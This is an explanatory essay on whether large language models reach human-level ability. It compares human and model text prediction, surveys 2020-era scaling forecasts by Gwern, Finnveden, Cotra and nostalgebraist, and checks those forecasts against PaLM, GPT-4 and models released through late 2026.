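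The guessing games, however, suggest that GPT-3 predicts text better than people do. At 4.2 bytes per token, its loss of 1.73 is about 0.6 bits per byte, while people scored 1.2 bits per character at best. GPT-3's error therefore looks like about half of a person's. The comparison is rough because GPT-3 had more context and was predicting different text, with capitals and punctuation, but it is still better evidence than Gwern had for the opposite conclusion.

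If Gwern's assumption had been right, a tenfold GPT-3 would still have been far worse than people at predicting text, because ten times the compute lowers the loss in this formula by only 10%. But GPT-3 was probably already better than people at this task, so we can't use the calculation to estimate how far it was from human ability.

### People against small models

Shlegeris and colleagues, mostly at the AI safety lab Redwood Research, tested people on the same task as the models, predicting tokens of web text. In their first experiment, 60 people made a total of 18,530 guesses, working through random passages by guessing each token and then seeing the right one.

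People guessed right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with about a 1,400th of GPT-3's parameters, beat every person. Practice didn't help much. Seven people each made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

Tokens are an awkward unit for people, who don't naturally divide text that way. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. That might be because people had struggled with the tokenizer, or because the filter removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do. A study of a podcast transcript also found a smaller gap, with an accuracy of 28% for a group of 50 people and 36% for GPT-2.

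The second experiment was meant to estimate human perplexity. In each round, 54 participants saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. They said how likely each token was to be the real one. These comparisons can be turned into a probability. If someone thinks "grass" is half as likely as "hay", "corn" is a quarter as likely as "hay", and nothing else is possible, then "hay" has a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%.

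A full calculation would take about 50,000 comparisons per token. Shlegeris and colleagues used only about ten, drew the alternatives mostly from tokens to which GPT-2 gave high probabilities, and weighted the answers to correct for this sampling. People again did worse than the smallest GPT-2 model.

This measure has serious weaknesses, and they don't all favour the same side:

- It covers only 120 tokens, and the loss varies a lot from token to token.
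- With so few comparisons, it tends to miss unlikely alternatives that people rate too highly, which makes people look better than they are. In tests on language models, the error reached about 0.5 bits.
- Participants could choose only from 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%, and some found the scoring confusing. A person who predicts well but expresses confidence badly would get a poor score.
- The calculation assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind and plays the best strategy.

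The human perplexity therefore doesn't belong on a loss curve. The ranking is more believable, because the simpler guessing experiment produced the same ranking. The older character games are also consistent with it. At 4.2 characters per token, their 1.22 to 1.3 bits per character corresponds to a perplexity of about 35 to 44. GPT-Neo-125M scored 29 on a different collection of text, though with a wide margin of error.

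### What equal loss would show

GPT-Neo-125M matched people's loss at less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, but it could not do most of the things that people do with language, so matching people's loss is not enough for human-level ability. Human-level ability also doesn't require a loss as low as GPT-2's, because people write more coherently than GPT-2 despite predicting text worse.

Shlegeris and colleagues explain this by the difference between writing and predicting. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, but a predictor has to weigh every plausible one, including those that differ only in spelling, layout or which obscure name comes next. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that models may predict better than people partly because they store more general knowledge, and warns that a good next-token predictor may still be bad at planning.

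Predicting text can also require more work than writing it. Someone who writes down the product of two seven-digit numbers probably used a calculator, but a model has to compute the digits without one or incur a higher loss.

### Does good prediction require understanding?

*The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that very good prediction must eventually involve understanding. A model first learns which letters are common, then words, then which words go together. Learning these removes most of the loss. The rest comes partly from much rarer mistakes, such as writing that ice cream left in a freezer will melt, or bringing a dead character back ten sentences later. Correcting them barely lowers the average loss. Gwern estimates that always getting "he" and "she" right, instead of guessing, saves less than 0.02 bits per character. But only a model that keeps track of what the text describes can correct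 all of these mistakes, so the last small reductions in loss may reflect the most intelligence.

Gwern then asks how anyone could deny that a model has understanding if it predicted every string as well as a person does. The challenge is reasonable, but it applies only to a model that matches people on every string, and an average loss can't show that a model does.

Suppose ten of the 1,000 tokens in a text depend on following an argument. A model has a loss of 2 on the ordinary tokens and 5 on those ten, while a person has losses of 3 and 0.1. The model has a much lower average loss, 2.03 compared with the person's 2.97, even though it can't follow the argument.

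The essay puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and suggests that a model would need true understanding to reach that level. None of the people in the betting experiments came close to 0.7. That figure is near Shannon's lower limit, an estimate of how well any predictor could do. By the rough conversion above, GPT-3 was already below 0.7.

Gwern had doubts too, because a model might need more text than exists to learn reasoning this way, or might keep lowering its loss by memorizing facts. GPT-3's success made Gwern take the argument more seriously. The argument does give a good reason to expect some reasoning to emerge from prediction, but it doesn't establish at what loss that would happen. A better test would compare people and models only on tokens that require reasoning to predict. LAMBADA is a step in that direction, though it tests one word per passage and has no properly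 measured human score.

### Epoch's direct approach

Epoch AI's "direct approach" estimates how much a model could write before a judge could tell its output from human text, so it doesn't require measuring how well people predict text. If a model's work on a task is indistinguishable from a person's, the model can presumably do the task. But a model might also do the task well in an obviously different style, so the method gives an upper bound on the scale needed.

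The calculation starts from the reducible loss, the part above the floor. Imagine an ideal judge who knows how probable each token is in human writing and how probable the model thinks it is. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds that a person wrote the text by the ratio of these probabilities. On human text, the logarithm of the odds grows by the reducible loss per token, on average. Starting from even odds, the judge reaches odds of K to 1 after about

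tokens needed = ln K ÷ reducible loss

In the corrected Chinchilla formula, GPT-3's reducible loss is 0.19, so the judge needs about 24 tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1. For a compute-optimal network ten times larger, the reducible loss is 0.05 and the judge needs about 93 tokens, or roughly 65 words. Keeping the judge unsure for 10,000 tokens, about the length of a long article, would take around 10³⁸ FLOP.

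People are far less perceptive than an ideal judge. GPT-3's short news articles were much longer than 24 tokens, and people still had difficulty recognizing them as machine-written. A forecast therefore depends on an uncertain estimate of how much more text a person needs than an ideal judge does. If a person needs 100 times as much, the compute for the 10,000-token article drops by a factor of more than 100 billion, from 10³⁸ to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is only slightly more than a compute-optimal tenfold GPT-3 would use.

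Lowering the floor from 1.82 to 1.77 doubles the larger network's reducible loss and halves the amount of text the judge needs. Scheibner and colleagues found that prediction keeps improving over thousands of characters, which suggests that a floor fitted to models with short inputs could be too high.

The reducible loss measures how quickly a judge recognizes human text as human, but not how quickly the judge recognizes a model's text as artificial. That depends on what the model writes, including how its mistakes lead to more mistakes. Even a perfect imitation would match the people who wrote the training text, so on a task that most of them would do badly, it wouldn't necessarily match an expert.

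## Why did some expect human-level ability from a network ten times the size of GPT-3?

GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 at almost everything, though its design was nearly the same. The main difference was that GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters. It was natural to expect another large increase in size to bring another leap, and some people tried to estimate how large a network would have to be to match human ability. A tenfold increase is at the optimistic end of their estimates from 2020 to 2022, and several well-known forecasts were much higher.

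Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, joked that, judging by GPT-3's performance, the answer to life, the universe and everything was 4.398 trillion parameters. The number is 2⁴², and 42 is the answer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. It is about 25 times GPT-3's size, but Hinton didn't base it on a calculation.

Gwern quotes the joke in *The Scaling Hypothesis* but also makes a more serious forecast. From a look at GPT-3's graphs, Gwern expected many benchmarks to be solved by 10 trillion parameters, 57 times GPT-3's size, including WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to. Gwern discusses scaling GPT-3 up 100 times to get human-like performance in many domains, and dismisses a tenfold increase as too modest to be interesting.

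Samuel Bowman of New York University said in New Scientist's 2021 article *Supersized AIs* that scaling up current methods significantly would probably make human-level language behaviour easy to attain, especially after "a decade or two of compute improvements". His forecast covers only language and allows for a large increase in compute. If the price of computing falls tenfold every eight or nine years, the same money would buy roughly 15 to 200 times as much compute after a decade or two.

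Others were impressed by GPT-3 but didn't say how large a network would need to be to reach human level. A contributor to *Philosophers On GPT-3* saw "hints of general intelligence" in the model because it could pick up tasks in many domains from a few examples. The contributor also thought GPT-3 was closer than any other system to passing for a person in conversation, but still not close.

In December 2020 Gwern noted that almost no researcher had said publicly what networks with 1, 10 or 100 trillion parameters could or couldn't do. The claim that a network ten times the size of GPT-3 would reach human level on "many tasks" is also vague, because the phrase could mean school tests or most paid work.

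### Extending GPT-3's few-shot curves

The simplest argument for the claim starts from GPT-3's test results. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of the model, each on 300 billion tokens, and gave them the same tests. Average accuracy rose with size, and it rose faster when the prompt included worked examples. It hadn't levelled off at 175 billion parameters. The largest version is 13 times the size of the second largest, so a network ten times the size of GPT-3 would be a proportionally smaller increase than one OpenAI had already made.

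That last step had greatly improved arithmetic. When given worked examples, the six smallest versions got fewer than 20% of two-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got more than half right, and the full GPT-3 got nearly all of them. If a single step could improve addition this much, another might do the same for a more valuable skill.

But the average curve exaggerates this effect. Ten of the benchmarks test arithmetic, while a typical category has four or five, so the sudden improvement in arithmetic raises the end of the curve. When Lukas Finnveden gave every category equal weight in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), most of the acceleration disappeared.

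Extending the curves one test at a time also gives a less optimistic forecast. *Predictions for GPT-N* fitted a trend to each test and concluded that about half of the skills would probably not improve much with size. The other half included trivia questions, arithmetic, anagrams and SuperGLUE (a set of eight language-understanding tests). A commenter replied that the skills with flat curves might turn out like arithmetic, which had also looked hopeless until the model was large enough. That could be true of any of them, but if a flat curve is compatible with both continued failure and a coming breakthrough, it gives no reason to expect the breakthrough at ten times GPT-3's size.

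### Finnveden's extrapolation

Finnveden did what many people had only imagined doing with GPT-3's graphs. The first step was to put all the tests on one scale:

normalized score = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (maximum − chance)

Chance is the score a model would get by guessing, or by always giving the most common answer. Where a human score was available, Finnveden assumed that the maximum was about 5% above it. For example, if people get 90% on a four-option test, the maximum is 95% and chance is 25%. A model that gets 60% then has a normalized score of 35 ÷ 70, or 50%, and people have a normalized score of 93%. Some of the maximums were guesses, such as 55% for the standard measure of translation quality.

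The second step was to plot the scores against loss instead of size. The smaller versions were unusually good for their size because they were trained on 300 billion tokens, which was more text than they needed according to Kaplan and colleagues' laws. A curve drawn against size would therefore rise too slowly. Finnveden was willing to assume that two models with equal loss do equally well on tests, however they reached that loss. If so, plotting against loss avoids the problem.

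The third step was to fit a straight line and an S-shaped curve to each category. Finnveden thought the straight lines would be too optimistic above about 90%, where progress usually slows. The S-shaped curves seemed more sensible but probably a bit pessimistic, since using them meant assuming that the slowdown would start soon.

Finally, Finnveden used Kaplan and colleagues' joint formula to convert loss back into parameters, text and compute. In that formula, a network with ten times the parameters needs about 5.5 times the text, and so about 55 times the compute.

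Most categories improved at similar rates, and GPT-3's results fit the trend from its smaller versions. The table gives Finnveden's judgements about when scores would approach the ceiling. The network sizes follow from the same formula.

| Compute, relative to GPT-3 | Network size, relative to GPT-3 | Would scores be near the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| 55 times | 10 times | Not discussed |
| 100 times | 14 times | It would be somewhat surprising |
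| 10,000 times | 200 times | Possibly |
| 100,000 to 1 million times | 750 to 2,800 times | More likely than not |

The earliest plausible point was about 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost around $1 billion in 2020. The compute in the last row would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, though Finnveden expected better methods and cheaper hardware to cut that to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years. A network ten times the size of GPT-3 comes before even the point at which Finnveden would have been surprised by success.

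Three categories didn't fit the pattern. ANLI, the test of whether one statement follows from another, was hard because people had written its questions over three rounds to fool language models. GPT-3 had barely begun to improve on it, so Finnveden left it out of the extrapolation. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words had stayed flat and then risen sharply. Finnveden suspected that narrow tasks like these depend on a trick that a model can apply reliably once it learns it.

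Gwern blamed the tokenizer, which splits numbers and words into pieces that hide their digits and letters. Writing large numbers with commas made GPT-3 much better at five-digit addition. If this explanation is right, GPT-3's most dramatic curve partly reflects the trouble that a badly designed input caused the smaller versions.

Finnveden did not think near-perfect scores would mean human-level ability in general. None of the tests requires a long-term plan, a deep understanding of a particular person or a new scientific idea. Finnveden's best guess was that a model could do almost perfectly on all of them and still be much worse than people at many important tasks. But developers could quite easily adapt such a model to customer service, booking appointments, copy-editing or finding errors in routine code.

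### How the forecast held up

Finnveden checked the forecast twice. The first follow-up, *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), covered Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, and the second covered PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Finnveden (2023) collected the original forecast and both follow-ups in a series on LessWrong, a discussion site.

| Model | Above the trend | On the trend | Below the trend | Average |
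|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | SuperGLUE | Common sense, reading | Completing passages, pronouns, question answering | On the trend |
| PaLM 2 | Much as for PaLM | Much as for PaLM | Much as for PaLM | About on the trend |
| GPT-4 | ARC, school science questions | HellaSwag, common sense | WinoGrande, DROP (reading with arithmetic) | On the trend |

The averages matched the forecast well, considering how few models it was based on. But Google and OpenAI had improved their methods since 2020, which should have put the new models above a trend that assumed GPT-3's methods. Finnveden therefore found PaLM's result slightly disappointing, and said much the same about GPT-4.

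The 2023 checks also rest on limited data. OpenAI reported GPT-4's results on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks, and outsiders had to estimate the model's training compute. The figures for PaLM 2's size and training text came from a press leak. By then, models had nearly solved several of the benchmarks, so a new model's scores had little room to miss the forecast.

The one important change in the 2023 update was to replace Kaplan and colleagues' laws with the Chinchilla formula, which predicts more improvement from the same compute. In the discussion of that update, Finnveden estimated that an average normalized score of 90% would take about ten times more compute, and 95% about a thousand times more. Based on the estimate Finnveden used for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a score of 90% would take about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

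A network ten times the size of GPT-3 would need 35 trillion tokens by the Chinchilla ratio, and training it on them would take 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By this estimate, it would come close to human scores on the tests in the GPT-3 paper. The 2020 forecast put a network of the same size far below human scores because, under Kaplan and colleagues' laws, it would train on less than 2 trillion tokens. The tenfold claim is therefore fairly accurate if "ten times larger" includes the extra text and "many tasks" means the language benchmarks researchers used in 2020.

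### Counting synapses

Another way to guess how large a network must be to reach human level is to assume it needs as many parameters as a brain has synapses, the connections between nerve cells. People learn partly through changes in the strength of their synapses, and a network learns through changes in its parameters, but the two may not be equivalent.

Comparing parameters with synapses does not support the expectation that a tenfold increase would be enough. Finnveden uses a figure of 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses for the brain, or about 1,100 for each of GPT-3's parameters. A network ten times larger, with 1.75 trillion parameters, would still have less than 1% as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Using a lower count of 10¹⁴ synapses, the figure would be just under 2%.

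The claim could hold only if one parameter did the work of about a hundred synapses, or if a language model needed only about a hundredth of a brain. The second idea isn't absurd, since a model that reads and writes text doesn't need the parts that move a hand. Finnveden considered lowering the estimate for this reason but had no idea whether language takes up more or less of the brain than planning and scientific thinking do. A model would also need to plan and think scientifically to do most human work.

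Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines, as summarized by Finnveden, makes a more careful comparison. It starts from an estimate of how many operations a brain does per second and raises this tenfold, to 10¹⁶, because artificial networks are probably less efficient. It then calculates the size of a network that does that much arithmetic on one second's worth of data. At about ten operations per parameter, the network would have 10¹⁵ parameters, more than 500 times as many as a network ten times the size of GPT-3.

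But Cotra's 80% interval for the size of a model that could transform society was very wide, running from 3 × 10¹¹ parameters, less than twice GPT-3's size, to 10¹⁸. A model ten times the size of GPT-3 is near the bottom of that interval. Someone who believed this forecast could reasonably have given the tenfold claim only a small chance of being true.

Cotra's calculation included the cost of training as well as the size of the network. That cost depends on how long it takes to find out whether a small change to the network has helped. For predicting text, this takes one token, which a person reads in about a quarter of a second. For learning a new kind of job, it might take days, and training could need 100,000 times as much data. A network of the right size could therefore reach human level at short tasks well before anyone could afford to train it on long ones.

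The Chinchilla results of 2022 moved the two kinds of forecast in opposite directions. A better split between parameters and text reaches a given test score with less compute, which brings the date closer for forecasts that target a score. But each parameter now needs more text, so training a network with a brain-sized number of parameters takes more compute. When Finnveden put the new ratio into a copy of Cotra's model, the median compute rose by a factor of roughly 300 (about 2.5 orders of magnitude). Because the same discovery helped one forecast and set back the other, at least one of them was very likely based on the wrong measure.

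### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern's argument relies less on any particular curve than on the strong scaling hypothesis. Gwern defines this as the claim that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. In this view, a powerful network is a scaled-up weak one, much as a human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain.

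Gwern also suggests why increasing a network's size should give it more than a larger memory. A big network contains a huge number of possible smaller networks, some of which memorize and some of which calculate. Memorizing is quicker to learn, and for a few thousand sums, a table of answers may even take up less room than a method of addition. But GPT-3's training text contains far too many sums for a table, so the network eventually uses the method instead. In the same way, training on enough slightly different tasks favours a general ability to work out what a new task requires.

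OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, yet it could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Gwern had expected the gains from size to fade by about 100 billion parameters and was surprised to see them continue. He also thought a network with trillions of parameters would be affordable, at perhaps $10 million to $100 million.

The blogger nostalgebraist, who signs as nost, set out the whole argument in order to dispute its last step. nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, divides it into four premises:

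1. More compute and text will keep lowering the loss, without any new ideas.
2. The loss could fall all the way to the irreducible loss, where no pattern remains to be learned.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities, because people have written advanced textbooks, debated economics and translated between every pair of languages.
4. The loss falls fast enough for an affordable increase in size to make a model noticeably more intelligent.

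nost accepted the first three. They could all be true even if human-level ability required a network 10¹⁰⁰ times larger, or if the abilities people care about were hidden in a last sliver of loss too small to measure. The tenfold claim needs a much stronger version of the fourth premise, in which a single step is enough to reach human level on many tasks.

### The predicted loss of a tenfold GPT-3

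The main evidence for the fourth premise was the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what another 30% would bring. But the two figures are in different units. The 3.3 is the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, while the 1.73 comes from a formula that uses natural logarithms. With natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was 2.3, so GPT-3 lowered it by only about a quarter. This agrees with Finnveden's graph, which shows a loss of 2.2 for the version of GPT-3 closest to GPT-2 in size.

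The mistake made Gwern's case look weaker than it was. A fall in loss of about a quarter had produced everything that impressed people about GPT-3. Gwern's next step, a thousandfold increase in compute, would lower the loss slightly more, by another 28%.

A tenfold increase in parameters is a smaller step. Kaplan and colleagues' law for parameters predicts a 16% lower loss if text is plentiful. GPT-3 was already somewhat short of text according to their joint formula for parameters and data, so the prediction depends on how much text the larger network gets. The table compares that formula with the two versions of the Chinchilla formula. The first column of losses is for the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which is about the size of GPT-2.

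| Formula | 1.3 billion parameters | GPT-3 | Ten times GPT-3, same text | Ten times GPT-3, 35 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, joint formula | 2.28 | 1.66 | 1.56 | 1.32 |
| Chinchilla, as published | 2.26 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 1.78 |
| Chinchilla, corrected | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.98 | 1.87 |

The formulas come from different collections of text, so the losses are comparable mainly within a row. With 35 trillion tokens, the larger network's loss is 21%, 11% and 7% lower than GPT-3's.

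Loss fell from the 1.3-billion-parameter model to GPT-3. Ten times GPT-3's parameters, with the same text, would lower loss further by only 12% to 17% of that amount, depending on the formula. If the larger network were trained on 35 trillion tokens, the further drop would be 53% to 83% of that amount.

According to these predictions, a network ten times the size of GPT-3 would have been substantially better if trained on enough text, though the improvement would have been smaller than the one that created the excitement. Without extra text, it would hardly have seemed different. None of the formulas shows where human-level ability begins, so people who expected it had to have another reason, usually a belief that one more improvement as large as the last would be enough.

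### Why sceptics expected less

nost questioned whether the last leap had been as large as it looked. The essay is a draft that nost gave up on finishing, and by the time it appeared nost no longer agreed with all of it. It is still the most detailed sceptical case from someone who thought large language models were a real advance.

It first criticizes the few-shot test. A researcher testing whether a mouse can solve a maze puts food at the end to give the mouse a reason to try. A language model has no such incentive to answer correctly, because it is trained to continue text plausibly, including text by people who get things wrong. A prompt may therefore fail to bring out an ability the model has.

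This understates every model's ability, but it can also exaggerate the benefit of size. A larger model is better both at the task and at guessing from the prompt which task is intended. The score combines the two, and readers tend to attribute all of the improvement to ability at the task.

Translation is an example of this. In experiments that nost describes, the pseudonymous researcher janus found that when GPT-3 failed to translate French without examples, it often produced no English at all, and instead printed a blank line or repeated the French sentence. When it did attempt a translation, it seemed to do about as well without examples as with them. The examples mostly helped GPT-3 recognize that it was supposed to translate, since it obviously hadn't learned French from a few dozen sentences in the prompt.

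nost also compared GPT-3 with BERT-Large, an older Google network about one five-hundredth of its size. After researchers had trained BERT-Large further on each task, it did about as well on most of them as GPT-3 did from a prompt. nost saw two possibilities. Either GPT-3 was far more capable than its scores showed, or a 500-fold increase in size had added very little. BERT-Large usually had more examples to learn from, so the comparison isn't quite even.

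In a note added four months later, nost reported that researchers had found a way to get much better results from GPT-type models, which made them competitive with BERT models of similar size. nost knew of no such test on a model as large as GPT-3. The finding supports the first possibility, since it shows that GPT-type models could do more than they had done with ordinary prompts. It also means that the few-shot curves were a poor basis for forecasts in either direction.

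Another part of the case is that training pushes a model to fix its worst weaknesses first, because doing so lowers the loss most. Raising the probability of a correct token from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers that token's loss by 2.3, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers it by only 0.6. nost concluded that even a small model becomes passable at nearly everything, and that a larger one mostly does the same things more reliably.

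This matched nost's experience running an automated blog with a series of models from 774 million to 6.1 billion parameters. nost read tens of thousands of their outputs and could barely notice each increase in size. Larger models made sense for longer, but their eventual mistakes were just as senseless. One GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film has Dumbledore die and later appear alive in the hospital, then turns into a cheerful film review.

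nost ran a more careful test using the presidents of the United States. OpenAI had reported that models of 100 million parameters named George Washington as every president, and that it took 3 billion parameters to get the order right. nost gave the models a list of presidents with their dates and looked at all the names to which they assigned a high probability. Small models often had the right name among their top ten guesses. The knowledge had grown gradually with size, and the original test had recorded only the point at which the right name came first.

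nost conceded that arithmetic was an exception, and later that BIG-Bench had early results in which two tasks improved suddenly at about 100 billion parameters. The claim that larger models never gain new abilities abruptly was therefore already in trouble in 2021, whatever the cause of those jumps.

### The reply from janus

janus thought the essay was excellent and disagreed with its conclusion. In a comment below it, janus argued that when a task takes many steps and any mistake is fatal, a gradual improvement in each step can make a sudden difference to the whole. A model that makes the same senseless mistakes, but less often than once per task, is a useful model.

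nost hadn't considered this argument and asked why, in that case, the quality of ordinary writing improves so smoothly, since a page of prose also takes hundreds of tokens. nost's own answer was that an odd word in a story is rarely fatal, and that even small models choose an acceptable next word nearly every time. The sudden improvement happens only while the success rate per step is passing through a certain range. For any particular task, that could be before GPT-3's size, at ten times its size or well beyond it.

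janus also had an example that helps both sides. GPT-3 sorted a list of five numbers correctly 28% of the time when janus described the task in plain English, and 50% of the time with ten examples. When janus wrote the request in the style of Python documentation, with no examples at all, it succeeded 76% of the time. The ability to sort was clearly there, as janus had said, and GPT-3 couldn't be relied on to use it, as nost had said. Someone measuring human level from the first prompt would have put GPT-3 much further from it than someone using the third.

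Their forecasts differed most on reasoning. nost predicted that larger models would automate the routine language work that people could already imagine giving to GPT-3. nost also expected their text to sound more like abstract reasoning, but thought they would remain weak at reasoning compared with their other abilities, and that their reasoning would accomplish little. janus asked how text that sounds like reasoning differs from actual reasoning, given that GPT-3 could sometimes follow an unfamiliar line of thought to the conclusion janus had reached. nost replied that nobody really knows what abstract reasoning is.

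## What could models do once they passed that size?

When nost and janus argued in 2021 about what a larger GPT-3 would do, they could experiment only on GPT-3 and smaller models. Developers have since passed ten times GPT-3's scale by several definitions, so we can check the speculation against real models.

### Ten times larger, in practice

Most leading companies no longer disclose the size of their best models, so the table uses models with published sizes, plus SemiAnalysis's 2023 estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI has never confirmed. Training compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

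| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2021) | 530 billion | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.7 |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| GPT-4 (2023), unconfirmed estimate | 1.8 trillion | 280 billion | 13 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 70 |
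| Falcon-180B (2023) | 180 billion | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 10 |

If "ten times larger" means ten times the compute, with the increase split evenly between parameters and text, the network would have about 550 billion parameters and 950 billion training tokens. Google's PaLM is very close to that. If it means ten times the parameters and ten times the text, training would take a hundred times GPT-3's compute. Meta used slightly more than that to train Llama 3.1 405B, but most of the increase went into text.

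Nobody seems to have trained a dense network of 1.75 trillion parameters on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, and after the Chinchilla results there was little reason to try. Training one that size on the compute-optimal amount of text would take about ten times as much compute as the largest run in the table.

GPT-4 has ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, according to the unconfirmed estimate. Whether it counts as the ten-times-larger network people were speculating about depends on how we count the parameters in a mixture of experts. Each layer of such a network has many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 384 experts in a layer, and the router picks eight.

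The total number of parameters limits how much a network can store, while the number active for each token determines how much arithmetic it does per token. In a dense network like GPT-3 the two numbers are the same, so a network where they differ has no exact dense equivalent. Some engineers estimate a rough equivalent by multiplying the two numbers and taking the square root. For Kimi K2 this gives about 180 billion, almost exactly GPT-3's size, though Kimi K2 has about six times as many total parameters as GPT-3 and less than a fifth as many active ones.

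A model's total parameter count can be a misleading guide to its ability. Within a year of GPT-3, Google had trained a network with about nine times as many parameters. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) describes this mixture-of-experts network, which had 1.6 trillion parameters, and another with 395 billion. The smaller one did about ten times as much arithmetic per token and scored higher on SQuAD, a reading test, by 89.6 to 87.7.

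### PaLM and GPT-4 against people

PaLM is the best test of what ten times GPT-3's compute could do with the methods of the time. In *PaLM* (2022), Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues compared the model with human raters on 58 BIG-Bench tasks. Given five worked examples in the prompt, PaLM scored higher overall than the average rater. The average rater still did better on 35% of the tasks, and the best raters scored well above PaLM overall.

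Google also tested PaLM on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. PaLM solved 58% of them when it wrote out its reasoning and had a calculator. Google put the average for children aged 9 to 12, for whom such problems are written, at 60%. The previous best was 55%, from GPT-3 after OpenAI had trained it on thousands of similar problems and added a second model to check its answers. PaLM, trained with eight times as much compute as GPT-3, did about as well with only a few examples.

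On the MMLU exam questions, PaLM scored 69.3%, less than two points above Chinchilla, which had an eighth of the parameters and used a quarter of the compute.

GPT-4 improved much more, scoring 86.4% on the same questions. Hendrycks and colleagues, who created MMLU, had found that ordinary online workers scored 34.5%, and put specialists at about 89.8%. The specialist figure combines 95th-percentile scores, for subjects with a real exam, with the researchers' own estimates for the rest. GPT-4 was therefore far above laypeople and close to a hypothetical panel of strong specialists, each answering in their own field.

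OpenAI's best-known claim was that GPT-4 passed a simulated American bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the percentile depends heavily on the comparison group. The 90th percentile appears to come from a comparison with people who took the February exam in Illinois, a weak group because many of them were retaking the exam after failing in July.

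| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | GPT-4's percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | |
| July test-takers | about 68th | about 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row and is well above the passing mark. Compared with qualified lawyers, though, GPT-4 was about average overall and near the bottom on the essays, the part of the exam most like a lawyer's work.

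Post-training contributed little to results like these, because pretraining had already supplied the knowledge. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams, OpenAI found that the base model averaged 73.7% and the finished GPT-4 averaged 74.0%. If GPT-4 is about ten times GPT-3's size, the speculation that such a network would reach human level was fairly accurate for written exams, though GPT-4 also had much more training text and three years of better methods.

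### Where models stand in late 2026

Comparisons with specialists have since become more common. People from other fields usually can't answer the GPQA science questions even when they can search the web. OpenAI had people with doctorates answer the hardest subset. They got 69.7%, ten points below o3-mini's score in early 2025.

Some newer results have no human score to compare with, because nobody had done the task before. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* (2026), it solved two open questions in black-hole physics on its own. A team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents also checked the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by computer in 30 hours, while the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 had finished only 26% in 18 hours. Mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London began a similar project in 2024 with five years of funding.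 The agents were far faster, though the comparison somewhat favors them because they could draw on years of published work by people.

Models can also carry out long engineering projects. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated over 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop, with drivers, windows and a login screen. Anthropic reported both this and the physics results itself, shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public.

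Ordinary office work is harder to judge and, apparently, harder to do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Epoch is one small organisation with demanding research work, so a model that fails there might satisfy another employer. But Hong specifies the tasks and the group of people the models were compared with, which most claims of human-level ability don't.

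Models also score well below the maximum on benchmarks of practical work. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, according to Journal du Net. On RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%, though GPT-6 Astra was only a few points behind Fable 5.2 at fixing software bugs.

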